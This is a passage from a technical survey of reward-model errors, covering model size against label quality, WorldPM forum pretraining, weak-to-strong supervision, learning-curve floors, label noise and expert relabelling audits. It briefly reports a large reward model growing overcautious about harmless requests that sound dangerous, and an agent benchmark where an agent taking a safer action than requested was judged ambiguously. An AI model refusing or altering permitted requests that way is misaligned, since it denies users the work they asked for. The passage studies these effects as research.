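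Stiennon and colleagues also tested the models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training. The smaller model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%, while the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Whether the larger model had reached the highest possible score depends on how the disagreement was distributed across pairs. If about a third of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, a perfect model would score only 67%. If every pair split the labellers in the same proportion, about 79% of labellers would side with the majority on each pair, and a perfect model would score 79%. Agreement between labellers therefore can't show whether a larger model would help unless several people label each pair.

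More recent comparisons mostly agree that size helps, with diminishing returns. The Nemotron-Cascade team trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on the same pairs:

| Parameters | RewardBench | "Chat Hard" subset |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| 72 billion | 95.2% | 89.7% |

The largest model made 40% fewer errors than the smallest. The team also found that smaller models' scores depended more on the style of a response and less on its overall quality. Training a larger model on the same labels reduced this reliance on style, but someone who saw only the 7-billion-parameter model might blame it entirely on the labels.

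*CodeScaler* (2026) describes reward models for computer code that scored 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Scores rose with size within this family, but even the smallest model beat AceCodeRM-7B, an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, by 6.6 points. Differences between the two families, which include their training data, therefore outweighed a fourfold difference in size.

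*SoliReward* (2025) reports that scaling reward models for generated video up to 8 billion parameters brought gains of up to 5 points on unfamiliar data. Going from 8 to 14 billion brought little further gain, and the average margin on unfamiliar data shrank. The paper suggests that the larger model had too little data and may have overfitted. If so, the plateau would reflect estimation error rather than flawed labels or a capacity limit. However, the shrinking margin is weak evidence of overfitting, since a model can become less confident without making more errors.

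A very large model isn't necessarily better at matching varied tastes. On the benchmark in *RMGAP*, a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters got 69.8% of pairs right, and a trained reward model with 8 billion got 70.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because only the smaller model was trained as a reward model, but it does show that general ability can't replace information about what a particular group of people wants.

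### WorldPM and the flat line

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed training preference models on votes from public forums before training them on human labels. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic researchers found that the forum data made later training more efficient, but they used only about 5,000 human preference samples and didn't investigate how the forum training itself scales.

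The WorldPM team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the better one. The team used each pair once in training and measured the models' loss on 12 test sets.

| Type of test | What decides the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
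| Adversarial (3 sets) | A planted flaw, such as a factual error or an off-topic reply | Loss fell steadily with more training data at every size |
| Objective (6 sets) | A checkable answer in mathematics, code, knowledge or instruction following | The 1.5B model didn't improve on any set, the 7B model improved slightly on two, and the 72B model improved on all |
| Subjective (3 sets) | The opinions of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss didn't fall with more data, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well |

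On the objective tests, more forum data made the 7B model worse at some of the harder tasks, including graduate-level science questions, while the 72B model kept improving. This is the pattern expected from a capacity limit. But the team chose the learning rate and batch size after trying alternatives on the 7B model, then used them for every size, which may have held back the other two models. The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which a shorter run would have missed. Repeated runs would show whether such a drop is typical.

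The team also found a problem in one of the objective test sets, which contained programming answers. In the pairs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the correct answer was usually shorter than the incorrect one, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness. A reward model could have scored well on these pairs just by preferring short answers, so the team removed them.

The subjective results are harder to interpret, partly because loss can rise without any increase in errors. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, always with a margin of 1 in favour of its choice. Its average loss is 0.61. If every margin doubles, the model makes the same choices but its loss rises to 0.73, because the loss function penalises confident mistakes heavily. A larger model could therefore look worse just because its margins are larger.

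Style is another difficulty. The team measured how closely choices follow length using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the order of the responses is random, someone who picks the longer response with probability q has a phi of 2q − 1, so picking it 60% of the time gives 0.2 and 70% of the time gives 0.4.

On held-out forum pairs, voters tended to favour longer answers, and the models favoured them more strongly than the voters did. This gap shrank with larger models and more training data. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer and on only 57% of the others. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The models thus learned the easy rule, that longer answers are preferred, before they learned its exceptions. Much of the length bias in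 a small or briefly trained reward model can therefore be a learning error that exaggerates a milder preference in the labels.

This creates a problem for tests in which the labellers like long answers. As a model grows and relies less on length, it judges content better but loses points where the labellers chose the longer response for its length. Suppose content decides 80% of the test labels and length decides the other 20%. A small model that is right on 70% of the content-based labels and picks the longer response in 75% of the length-based cases scores 71%. A larger model with rates of 74% and 59% also scores 71%, so the test shows no improvement even though the larger model judges content better.

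The WorldPM team corrected for this by adding style to the model's prediction. Let D be the margin, and let Z₁ to Z₄ be the differences between the two responses in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The adjusted margin is

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄.

The team chose α and the βs to minimise the loss on the test labels. Every model then gets full credit for the labellers' style preferences, whether or not its own scores reflect them, so any remaining differences between models should come from content. For the uncorrected comparison, the team set the βs to zero but still fitted α, which removes the effect of overconfidence there too.

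With this correction, the 72B model overtook the 7B model on the Chatbot Arena and trained-annotator test sets but remained slightly behind on the set labelled by GPT-4. The correction changed the results a lot on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. Careful annotation seems to make a test less sensitive to style.

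The flat line across model sizes was therefore partly an artefact of the tests. The flat line across amounts of training data is still unexplained, because loss on the subjective sets didn't improve with more pairs even after the correction. The team suspects that forum voters and the test labellers disagree about more than style. The correction also doesn't settle whether a preference for length is a label error, because it fits the labellers' taste and doesn't test whether the longer responses were better.

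Best-of-N sampling gave similar results. The team generated 256 responses to each prompt and had the reward models choose among them. The 72B model chose shorter responses than the 7B model. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B model's choices were clearly better. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no such instructions, the difference appeared only after a correction for length.

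Results did get worse with size on pairs about harmful requests, where more forum data lowered the 1.5B model's loss, left the 7B model's roughly level and raised the 72B model's. The team suggests that the models became too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The largest model may have picked up this caution by learning the voters' labels too well. It may also have applied a sensible rule too broadly.

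### Better pretraining at the same size

To see whether forum training was useful as preparation, the WorldPM team then trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets. Half of the models started from WorldPM and half from the original Qwen2.5 models. The models without WorldPM provide another comparison of sizes, with corrections for style:

| Training data | Knowledge questions, 7B and 72B | Mathematics, 7B and 72B | Human preferences, 7B and 72B |
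|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 63.6% and 70.2% | 70.7% and 72.8% | 63.3% and 64.8% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 65.6% and 72.4% | 72.1% and 73.7% | 63.2% and 65.1% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 68.0% and 79.0% | 76.6% and 87.8% | 66.2% and 68.1% |

On knowledge and mathematics, the gap between the two models was widest with the most data, at about 11 points. If size only reduced the number of examples a model needs, the gap should have shrunk as the data grew. This suggests that the 7B model has a capacity limit, or at least that there was knowledge it couldn't learn from 800,000 pairs. But the datasets also differ in content and quality, so samples of different sizes from a single dataset would have given stronger evidence. On human preferences, the larger model never led by more than two points.

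Starting from WorldPM improved most results without adding any parameters, and it helped most when human labels were scarce. On the knowledge questions, it raised the 72B model's accuracy by 4.8 points with 7,000 pairs, 2.7 with 100,000 and 0.3 with 800,000. Forum training seems to have worked mainly as a substitute for human labels, so it mostly removed estimation error. The Nemotron-Cascade team saw a similar pattern with 82,000 pairs. A model that started from WorldPM was ahead early in training, but an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%.

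The WorldPM team also kept the size fixed at 7 billion parameters and changed the labels. They discarded forum pairs in which an existing reward model gave the higher score to the answer with fewer votes. For pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora, this filtering raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.9% to 74.4%. For StackExchange, where moderation is stricter, accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 73.5%. A team working with the Quora data could have mistaken a label problem for a capacity limit.

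A model trained only on the StackExchange pairs that the filter rejected most strongly scored 24.6% on RM-Bench. Reversing all of its answers would have raised the score to 75.4%, so the discarded pairs were not random noise. The team concludes that forum votes that seem wrong may express genuine preferences and that filtering merely imposes the filter's own taste. That is reasonable for matters of opinion, but the model also chose the wrong answer 65% of the time on questions with checkable answers. If labels are judged by correctness, most of those votes were probably errors.

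### Strong models with weak labels

In a normal scaling ablation, nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this by creating the flawed labels themselves. They trained a small "supervisor" model on human labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a larger "student" model on the supervisor's labels, and another model of the student's size on the human labels. The result is a measure called the performance gap recovered:

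PGR = (student − supervisor) / (large model with human labels − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with human labels. Suppose the supervisor is 65% accurate and the large model trained on human labels is 75% accurate. At a PGR of 0.1, the student is 66% accurate. Using a larger model with the same flawed labels gained one percentage point, and correcting the labels would gain nine more.

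PGR was often above 50% for the largest students on standard language tasks. On reward modelling, with the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Label quality mattered far more than size in that experiment. Burns and colleagues raised PGR to 30–40% by first training the student to produce the responses in the dataset, without using the preference labels, and by stopping training at the best moment. The stopping rule relied on the true labels, so it isn't practical, but it shows that the students got worse when they trained too long on the supervisor's mistakes.

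Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. With unlimited data and training, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would copy every error, so this pattern probably depends on short training runs. It may also depend on the kind of error. A small model's mistakes can be hard for a larger model to predict, but human mistakes may be easier because language models learn from so much human writing.

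Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment on six public preference datasets, including Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. With the basic method, PGRs ranged from −89% to about 1,000%. The range is so wide because PGR divides by the gap between the larger and smaller models trained on human labels, which can be tiny. Dividing each student's gain by its PGR recovers that gap. The Llama model with eight billion parameters beat the one with one billion by 1.9 to 5.3 points. For Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from about 0.1 to 3.5 points. On some of these datasets, then, a larger model gained almost nothing, at least as measured by the datasets' own labels.

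Le and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it hadn't trained on. With the basic method, students scored an average of 6.4 points below the reference models, and the supervisor's labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. Most of the shortfall remained when the large model trained on human labels, so neither cleaner labels from the same dataset nor a larger supervisor would have fixed it. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so a coverage gap or a conflict between standards is a more likely cause.

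### More thought per judgement

o3-mini's results on JudgeBench showed that reasoning time is also a form of capacity. A second test could therefore keep the judge's size fixed and let only some versions reason before giving a verdict. If reasoning corrects an error, the model had the necessary knowledge but couldn't apply it in one step.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold reward model on votes for Reddit stories and used it to label pairs of stories. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges gave only a verdict and others reasoned first. On held-out pairs with gold labels, the judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a majority vote raised accuracy a little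 further.

The same gold model labelled the training and test pairs, so differences between human labellers can't explain the remaining errors. The training method can explain many of them. A four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 60.0% before training, 60.7% after training on its own successful reasoning, 64.7% after training on a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. A researcher who had tried only the first two training methods might have concluded that the model was too small, or that reasoning doesn't help in judging stories. The 2025 paper that introduced the story dataset did find that reasoning can make judgements of creative writing less accurate.

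The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges with ordinary supervised training, so either the reasoning or the reinforcement learning could explain the higher accuracy. The advantage also didn't carry over to the judges' main use, which is training other models. When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train language models to write stories, the verdict-only judges produced better writers in seven of eight settings, according to the gold model. The gold model also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share their biases. A different AI judge preferred the stories from models trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show a difference.

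Giving the judge tools extends the same test. If it corrects an error once it can run code or look up a fact, it lacked information, and a larger model might have needed to memorise that information to do as well. For some tasks, a tool can replace the reward model entirely. The Nemotron-Cascade team kept mathematics prompts away from their 72-billion-parameter reward model and used a program that checks final answers instead. In early experiments that left those prompts in, the trained model's score on a mathematics competition fell by 2%.

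## What does the shape of the learning curve reveal?

To plot a learning curve, researchers train the same reward model on larger and larger samples of the same preference pairs and measure its test error at each sample size. If the error is still falling at the largest sample, more data of the same kind should help. If the curve has levelled off well above zero, a shortage of data can't explain the errors that remain.

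The usual formula for the curve is

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b),

where n is the number of training pairs and a and b are positive. The second term is estimation error, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and b sets how quickly. The constant c is the error floor, the level that the curve approaches with unlimited data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that studies comparing different formulas often find that this one fits well. A few found clear exceptions, including two problems with binary inputs where the error fell exponentially.

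The floor combines several sources of error, and a single curve can't separate them. Capacity error, systematic errors in the training labels, and errors of any kind in the test labels all raise the floor. A coverage gap can also raise it if the test set contains kinds of response that the training pairs lack.

The curve's floor also depends on who labelled the test set. Systematic errors in the training labels raise the floor if experts labelled the test set, but hardly raise it if the training annotators did.

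### Calculating the floor

Suppose a reward model's error is 30% after training on 1,600 pairs, 25% after 6,400 and 22.5% after 25,600. Each step quadruples the data. The first lowers the error by 5 points and the second by 2.5, so if the pattern continues, later steps will bring 1.25 points, then 0.625, and so on. Those future gains add up to 2.5 points, which puts the floor at 20%. The full curve is 20 + 400/√n, in percentage points. For any three errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ measured at equal ratios of n, the floor is

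c = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂).

If the last error had been 23.0%, the estimated floor would be 21.7%, and if it had been 22.0%, the estimated floor would be 17.5%. Differences of half a point could easily be luck, because with 2,000 test pairs the standard error of a single measurement near 22.5% is √(0.225 × 0.775 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. A one-point mistake in either of the last two measurements moves the estimated floor by roughly four points. If each model had its own test set of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the estimated floor would be about 5.5 points. A curve with no floor, falling very slowly towards zero, passes within half a point of all three measurements.

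Testing every model on the same pairs makes the estimate of the floor more precise. If those pairs are slightly harder than average, all three errors rise together, and the estimated floor rises by about the same amount instead of four times as much. Models trained on samples of the same data also tend to fail on the same pairs. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.7, the standard error of the floor falls from 5.5 points to about 3. Sharing test pairs doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of training pairs or the random seed, so each sample size still needs several training runs.

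A wider range of sample sizes helps more. With measurements at 1,600, 25,600 and 409,600 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.8 points even with separate test sets, because the last model's error would already be within a point of the floor. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing b. If b were known to be 0.5, the original three measurements would give a standard error of only 1.2 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that the uncertainty in a fitted floor is tied to the uncertainty in the other two constants. It suggests repeating runs with different seeds and checking whether the fitted curve predicts a run left out of the fit. Three measurements can't test the formula, because it fits them perfectly whether or not it is right. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits the same formula to seven sample sizes, which leaves enough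 measurements to check it.

Even a large number of runs may not be enough to estimate the floor reliably. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the loss of small language models as both model size and training data grew. They compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed closely near the measured points, but their estimated floors differed greatly. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a floor estimate is unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

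They also found no visible trend when they tried only four training settings per size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Reward models may be less sensitive to the choice of settings because they start from pretrained networks. Still, a team that tunes its settings on the full dataset and reuses them on small samples could make the small-sample errors too high, which would make the curve look steeper than it is.

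### Random errors stretch the curve

Random label errors mainly slow learning down. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) shows that if a share f of the labels are flipped at random, n labels are worth about n(1 − 2f)² correct ones. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) finds the same relationship for direct preference optimisation, with a bound on estimation error proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2f) for a model with d parameters. Both results apply to training methods that correct the loss for a known flip rate, so ordinary training may do somewhat worse.

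Putting the exchange rate into the learning curve gives

error(n) = c + a(1 − 2f)^(−2b)·n^(−b).

The floor and the exponent stay the same, and only the multiplier grows. In the example, flipping 20% of the training labels would change the curve from 20 + 400/√n to 20 + 667/√n. The three errors would be 36.7%, 28.3% and 24.2%, and the model would need about 71,000 pairs to reach the 22.5% it previously reached with 25,600. Someone who saw only the second curve could not tell that the labels were noisy, because a harder task with perfect labels could produce the same curve.

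The floor remains because random flips don't change which model is best, as long as f is below one half. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that choosing the model with the fewest errors on noisy data still works because the flips preserve this ordering. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested networks on handwritten digits whose labels were right only slightly more often than chance. The networks still classified more than 90% of digits correctly, but they needed more examples as the noise increased. Reward models are a slight exception because flips can create inconsistent margins.

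All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. Many teams take their test set from the same data as their training set, so flips affect both. With 20% flips in each, the measured floor in the example rises from 20% to 32%. The falling part returns to 400/√n because the flipped test labels shrink the differences between models by the same factor that the flipped training labels had stretched them. The two factors cancel exactly only when b is 0.5. Random noise that slowed learning without changing the floor would then appear to raise the floor without slowing learning.

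More data from the same labellers doesn't correct their systematic errors. In the earlier example of labellers who prefer longer responses, the model that best fits the labels is wrong on 30% of pairs in a test set labelled by experts, and more of the same data won't bring its error below that. The error could even rise with more data if a briefly trained model still relied on what it had learned in pretraining and a longer-trained one had picked up the labellers' preference for length. The formula can't describe a rising curve, so fitting it would hide the rise, which is the most informative part of the result.

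Where a curve flattens also depends on the test. In Wang and colleagues' WorldPM experiments, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss on three sets of subjective preferences levelled off at about 3 million pairs. When the model chose among sampled responses, its results peaked at about 600,000 pairs on AlpacaEval but kept improving until about 10 million on Arena Hard. A team that used only AlpacaEval would have stopped collecting data long before results on Arena Hard stopped improving.

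### Splitting the floor

To separate the parts of the floor, a team can fit several curves, changing the model's size and the quality of its labels. Suppose experts have checked the test set and the team finds these floors (the numbers are invented):

| Model size | Original training labels | Corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 24% | 17% |
| 8 billion | 20% | 10% |
| 70 billion | 19% | 6% |

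Correcting the labels lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's floor by 10 points, while moving to 70 billion parameters with the original labels lowers it by one, so the labels are the larger problem. With correct labels, the same increase in size lowers the floor by four points, because the larger model can learn distinctions that the original labels obscured. Together the two changes lower the floor by 14 points, but there is no single correct way to divide that reduction between them, because the share due to capacity is either one point or four, depending on which change comes first.

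The last 6% could come from remaining errors in the test labels, disagreement among the experts, a coverage gap, or a capacity limit that even the largest model shares. Test-label errors are the easiest to study because the team can score the same trained models against both the original and the corrected test labels, with no further training.

Six floors that each have a standard error of three points are precise enough to detect a 10-point effect but not a four-point one. Comparing the models' errors at the largest sample size they share is safer because it requires no extrapolation, and the floors are best treated as a rough guide.

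Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the layers of a language model, and their conclusion depended on how they extrapolated. When they fitted a separate floor for each arrangement, the one that did worse at every size they tested appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes. When they assumed a shared floor, it never did. A shared floor would be a reasonable assumption for comparing correct labels with randomly flipped ones. It would make no sense for comparing small and large reward models, because it assumes that they have the same capacity error, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

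### A telephone network in 1994

The method of increasing a model's capacity to find a dataset's limits is much older than reward models. *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* (Cortes, Jackel and Chiang, 1994) applied it to the AT&T telephone network, using three weeks of error records to predict whether a long-distance line would have trouble the following week. A third of the 16,325 examples ended in trouble, so always predicting "no trouble" would be wrong 33% of the time.

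Cortes, Jackel and Chiang's method has two steps. The first estimates the error floor for a model of a given size without collecting more data. A model trained on a small sample fits some of the sample's chance patterns, so its training error is below the floor and its test error is above it. As the sample grows, both errors approach the floor. Earlier theory and experiments, including *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993), had suggested that the floor could be predicted from modest samples, and this method estimates it by averaging the two errors. The second step repeats the estimate for larger and larger models. Error from limited capacity should shrink as the models grow, and the level at which the floor stops falling should be the limit set by the data.

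A linear classifier had a training error of 28% and a test error of 32%, which gives an estimated floor of 30%. Among neural networks with between 3 and 40 hidden units, the lowest test error was 29%, with 5 units. Larger networks overfitted and did worse on the test set, but their estimated floor kept falling until it levelled off at 24% at around 30 units. A different type of classifier gave 25%. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang therefore conjectured that no model could predict more than about 75% of cases correctly from those records.

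According to the estimate, about five of the 29 points of error in the best test score were due to limited data, and the other 24 were due to the records themselves. But the estimate doesn't show what was wrong with the records. The labels may have been accurate and the measurements too crude to predict a failure a week ahead. The test examples also came from the same database, so a consistent mistake in the labels would not have shown up.

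The averaging step is also risky with modern reward models, because it works only when the training set is too large for the model to memorise. A network with billions of parameters can memorise a typical preference dataset if it sees each pair several times, which brings its training error close to zero. If its test error is 25%, the average would give a floor of about 12.5% regardless of label quality. Fitting a curve to several sample sizes avoids this problem but requires more training runs.

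### Estimating the limit from repeated labels

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate part of the error floor without training a model. Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer response A to response B. The best prediction of one annotator's choice is the majority's choice, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposes averaging this probability over all items to estimate the irreducible error, or Bayes error. For three pairs on which 95%, 70% and 55% of annotators agree, the estimate is (5% + 30% + 45%) / 3, or about 27%.

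If a reward model's learning curve approaches 32% error on labels from the same annotators, and the irreducible error is 30%, capacity error can account for only about two points. This is a much stronger test than the learning curve alone, but estimating the irreducible error takes many labels per pair. With one label, the observed share of annotators preferring a given response is always 0 or 1, so the estimated error is zero. With a few labels, chance majorities make annotators seem to agree more than they do. If the true share is 70% for every pair, five labels per pair give an average estimate of 25% instead of 30%, so a perfect reward model would seem to have about five points of capacity error.

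*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias is always downwards. With m labels per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear cases but only 1/√m for evenly split ones. For a set of photographs with about 50 labels each, it is at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas the earlier bound allowed 56. Almost all of those photographs are easy to classify as an animal or an object. Preference data probably contains far more pairs that split labelers almost evenly, so it would need more labels per pair for the same precision.

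The same photographs show how the estimate can go wrong. Ishida and colleagues found that an image classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. They first suspected that it had overfitted to the test set, but its error stayed below the minimum on a fresh set of images. A difference in labelling was the better explanation. The official labels started from searches for full-size images, while the repeated labels came from people who saw only tiny, blurred versions and disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from the repeated ones, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. Irreducible error therefore depends on how the data were labelled, so repeated labels from crowd workers can't set the limit for a test set labelled by experts.

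The estimate also misses mistakes that most annotators share, since a near-unanimous pair adds little to it whether or not the majority is right.

A team that can't afford many human labels might ask an AI judge how confident it is in each choice and use the answer in place of p. Ushio and colleagues show that this can fail even if the judge is calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A judge that always reports 50% can be perfectly calibrated, yet it would give an irreducible error of 50% for a set of pairs on which every annotator agrees. Ushio and colleagues propose collecting one human label per item and adjusting the judge's confidences to fit those labels without changing their order (a method called isotonic regression). With enough items the estimate becomes accurate, if the judge ranked the items correctly from least to most likely. This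 condition is hard to meet for preference pairs, since a judge that overrates long responses would get the order wrong.

### One shape for clean and noisy labels

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias controlled both the labels and the size of the reward model. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the reward models trained on them were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 600 responses and arranged them into 300 pairs. They then trained the Qwen3 models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding more prompts each time.

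They measured how much the reward models improved best-of-N sampling, not the share of held-out pairs the models got wrong. For 128 new prompts, each reward model chose among up to 8,192 responses, and the gold model scored the choice. Each reward model's result was its highest average gain at any N.

Their theory predicts that this gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The highest of m random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, so the best response a policy can knowingly choose improves at about this rate. The gain also can't exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and K measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

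In the noiseless condition, the label always favoured the response with the higher gold score. In the noisy condition, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation in best-of-N gain that the predicted form explains:

| Reward model | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
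| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | No result in the main table |

The same form fitted in every case, even with a third of the labels changed, so the shape of the curve didn't reveal the noise. The noisy fits were a little looser, but the noiseless fit for the largest model was also looser than those for the smaller two, so an R² of 0.96 alone couldn't identify the condition. The evidence on noise covers only the two smaller models.

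The curve may keep its shape because label noise acts like a reduction in the number of labels. If each noisy label is worth a fixed fraction of a correct one, noise multiplies M by a constant, which only subtracts a constant from log M. Uniform flips at 33.6% would make each label worth about a ninth of a correct one. That would lower log M by 2.2 everywhere, compared with the experiment's range of 6.4 to 12.6. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because Bradley–Terry noise mostly changes the labels of close pairs.

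The experiment also reveals little about the curve's exact shape. For the smallest model, a curve based on log M fitted about as well as one based on √(log M), with R² values of 0.990 on noiseless labels and 0.954 on noisy ones. Both curves keep rising slowly forever, so neither has a floor, and these results can't be used to estimate c. Because the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, it favoured no particular kind of response. The experiment therefore didn't test systematic label errors, which should raise a floor.

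R² measures how closely the points follow a fitted line, regardless of the line's height and slope. Noise could lower the gain at every M and still leave R² high. This experiment has a noiseless curve for comparison, so a researcher could measure that loss directly. A team working with human labels has no such curve unless it pays someone to produce more accurate labels for the same pairs.

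## What does relabelling by experts reveal?

When experts judge a dataset's pairs again, a team gets reference judgements to compare with both the recorded labels and the reward model's choices. Expert time is expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) offered specialists $250 an hour to judge AI responses to questions about images. Most teams therefore relabel only a sample, and how they pick it can change the estimated accuracy by several points.

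### Why checking the disagreements isn't enough

Suppose a reward model contradicts the label on 250 of 1,000 test pairs, so its measured accuracy is 75%. The team sends those 250 pairs to experts, who find that 100 of the labels were wrong. The team adds those 100 pairs to the 750 agreements and reports an accuracy of 85%.

That figure is too high, because the team rechecked only the pairs where the model disagreed with the label. Such an audit can raise the model's score but never lower it. Experts also have to check the pairs where the two agree, since both may be wrong. If 10% of the labels in a random sample of these agreements are wrong, the model is wrong on about 75 of the 750 pairs, and its estimated accuracy drops to 77.5%.

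| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the label | 675 (model right) | 75 (model wrong) |
| Model contradicts the label | 150 (model wrong) | 100 (model right) |

Of the labels, 17.5% are wrong. If those errors were independent of the model's, correcting for random flips would put the model's true accuracy at (0.75 − 0.175) / (1 − 0.35), or 88%. The audit's figure is much lower because the model is wrong on 43% of the mislabelled pairs (75 of 175) but only 18% of the others (150 of 825). Either the model learned the labellers' mistakes, or the same pairs are hard for both people and the model.

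If the experts checked all 250 disagreements and 200 of the agreements, the standard error of the 77.5% would be about 1.4 points for this test set and 1.9 points for new pairs of the same kind. If they instead used about 290 of the 450 judgements on agreements, the 1.4 points would fall to 1.2. Most of the uncertainty is in the agreements because there are three times as many of them.

A one-sided audit also distorts comparisons between models. If the team corrects only the labels that its own model contradicted, a rival model tested on the revised labels is still marked wrong wherever it alone contradicted an incorrect label.

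### Running the audit

1. Write down what makes a response better, including how much weight to give to length, style and small errors.
2. Sample at random from both the agreements and the disagreements, and weight the results by the size of each group.
3. Hide the label and the model's choice from the experts, and shuffle the order of the responses. Most participants in Wu's swapped-choice study defended an answer they had rejected, so an expert who sees the existing label may defend that too.
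4. Have at least three experts judge each pair independently, and let them call a tie. Forcing a choice between equally good responses produces a coin flip that can look like a label error.
5. Measure agreement before the experts talk to each other, then have them discuss the pairs on which they differ.
6. Keep every expert's original verdict and reasons.
7. Report a margin of error, and list the unresolved pairs separately.

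*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems that act in the physical world recognise risks, reports agreement between the scores two experts gave independently, before they settled their differences. Agreement measured after a discussion would mostly reflect the discussion rather than the experts' independent judgements.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

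κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each verdict. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers checked 200 of the agents' tool calls. One marked 197 as correct and 3 as uncertain, and the other marked 192 as correct and 8 as incorrect. They agreed 95.5% of the time, but people who used "correct" that often would agree on 94.6% of calls by chance, so kappa was only 0.17. The reviewers had different views on whether a safer action than the one requested counts as correct, and the team decided not to rely on that measure.

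### Experts and crowd workers

A team that can't afford experts usually hires crowd workers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much this choice matters in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators had assumed that annotators within each group don't vary, but the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

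Each group had two people, so half of the expert "majorities" would depend on a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

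Jha found similar results in MT-Bench, which has different tasks and models, by comparing labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from the experts they had recruited. On 246 pairs with no disagreement within either group, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

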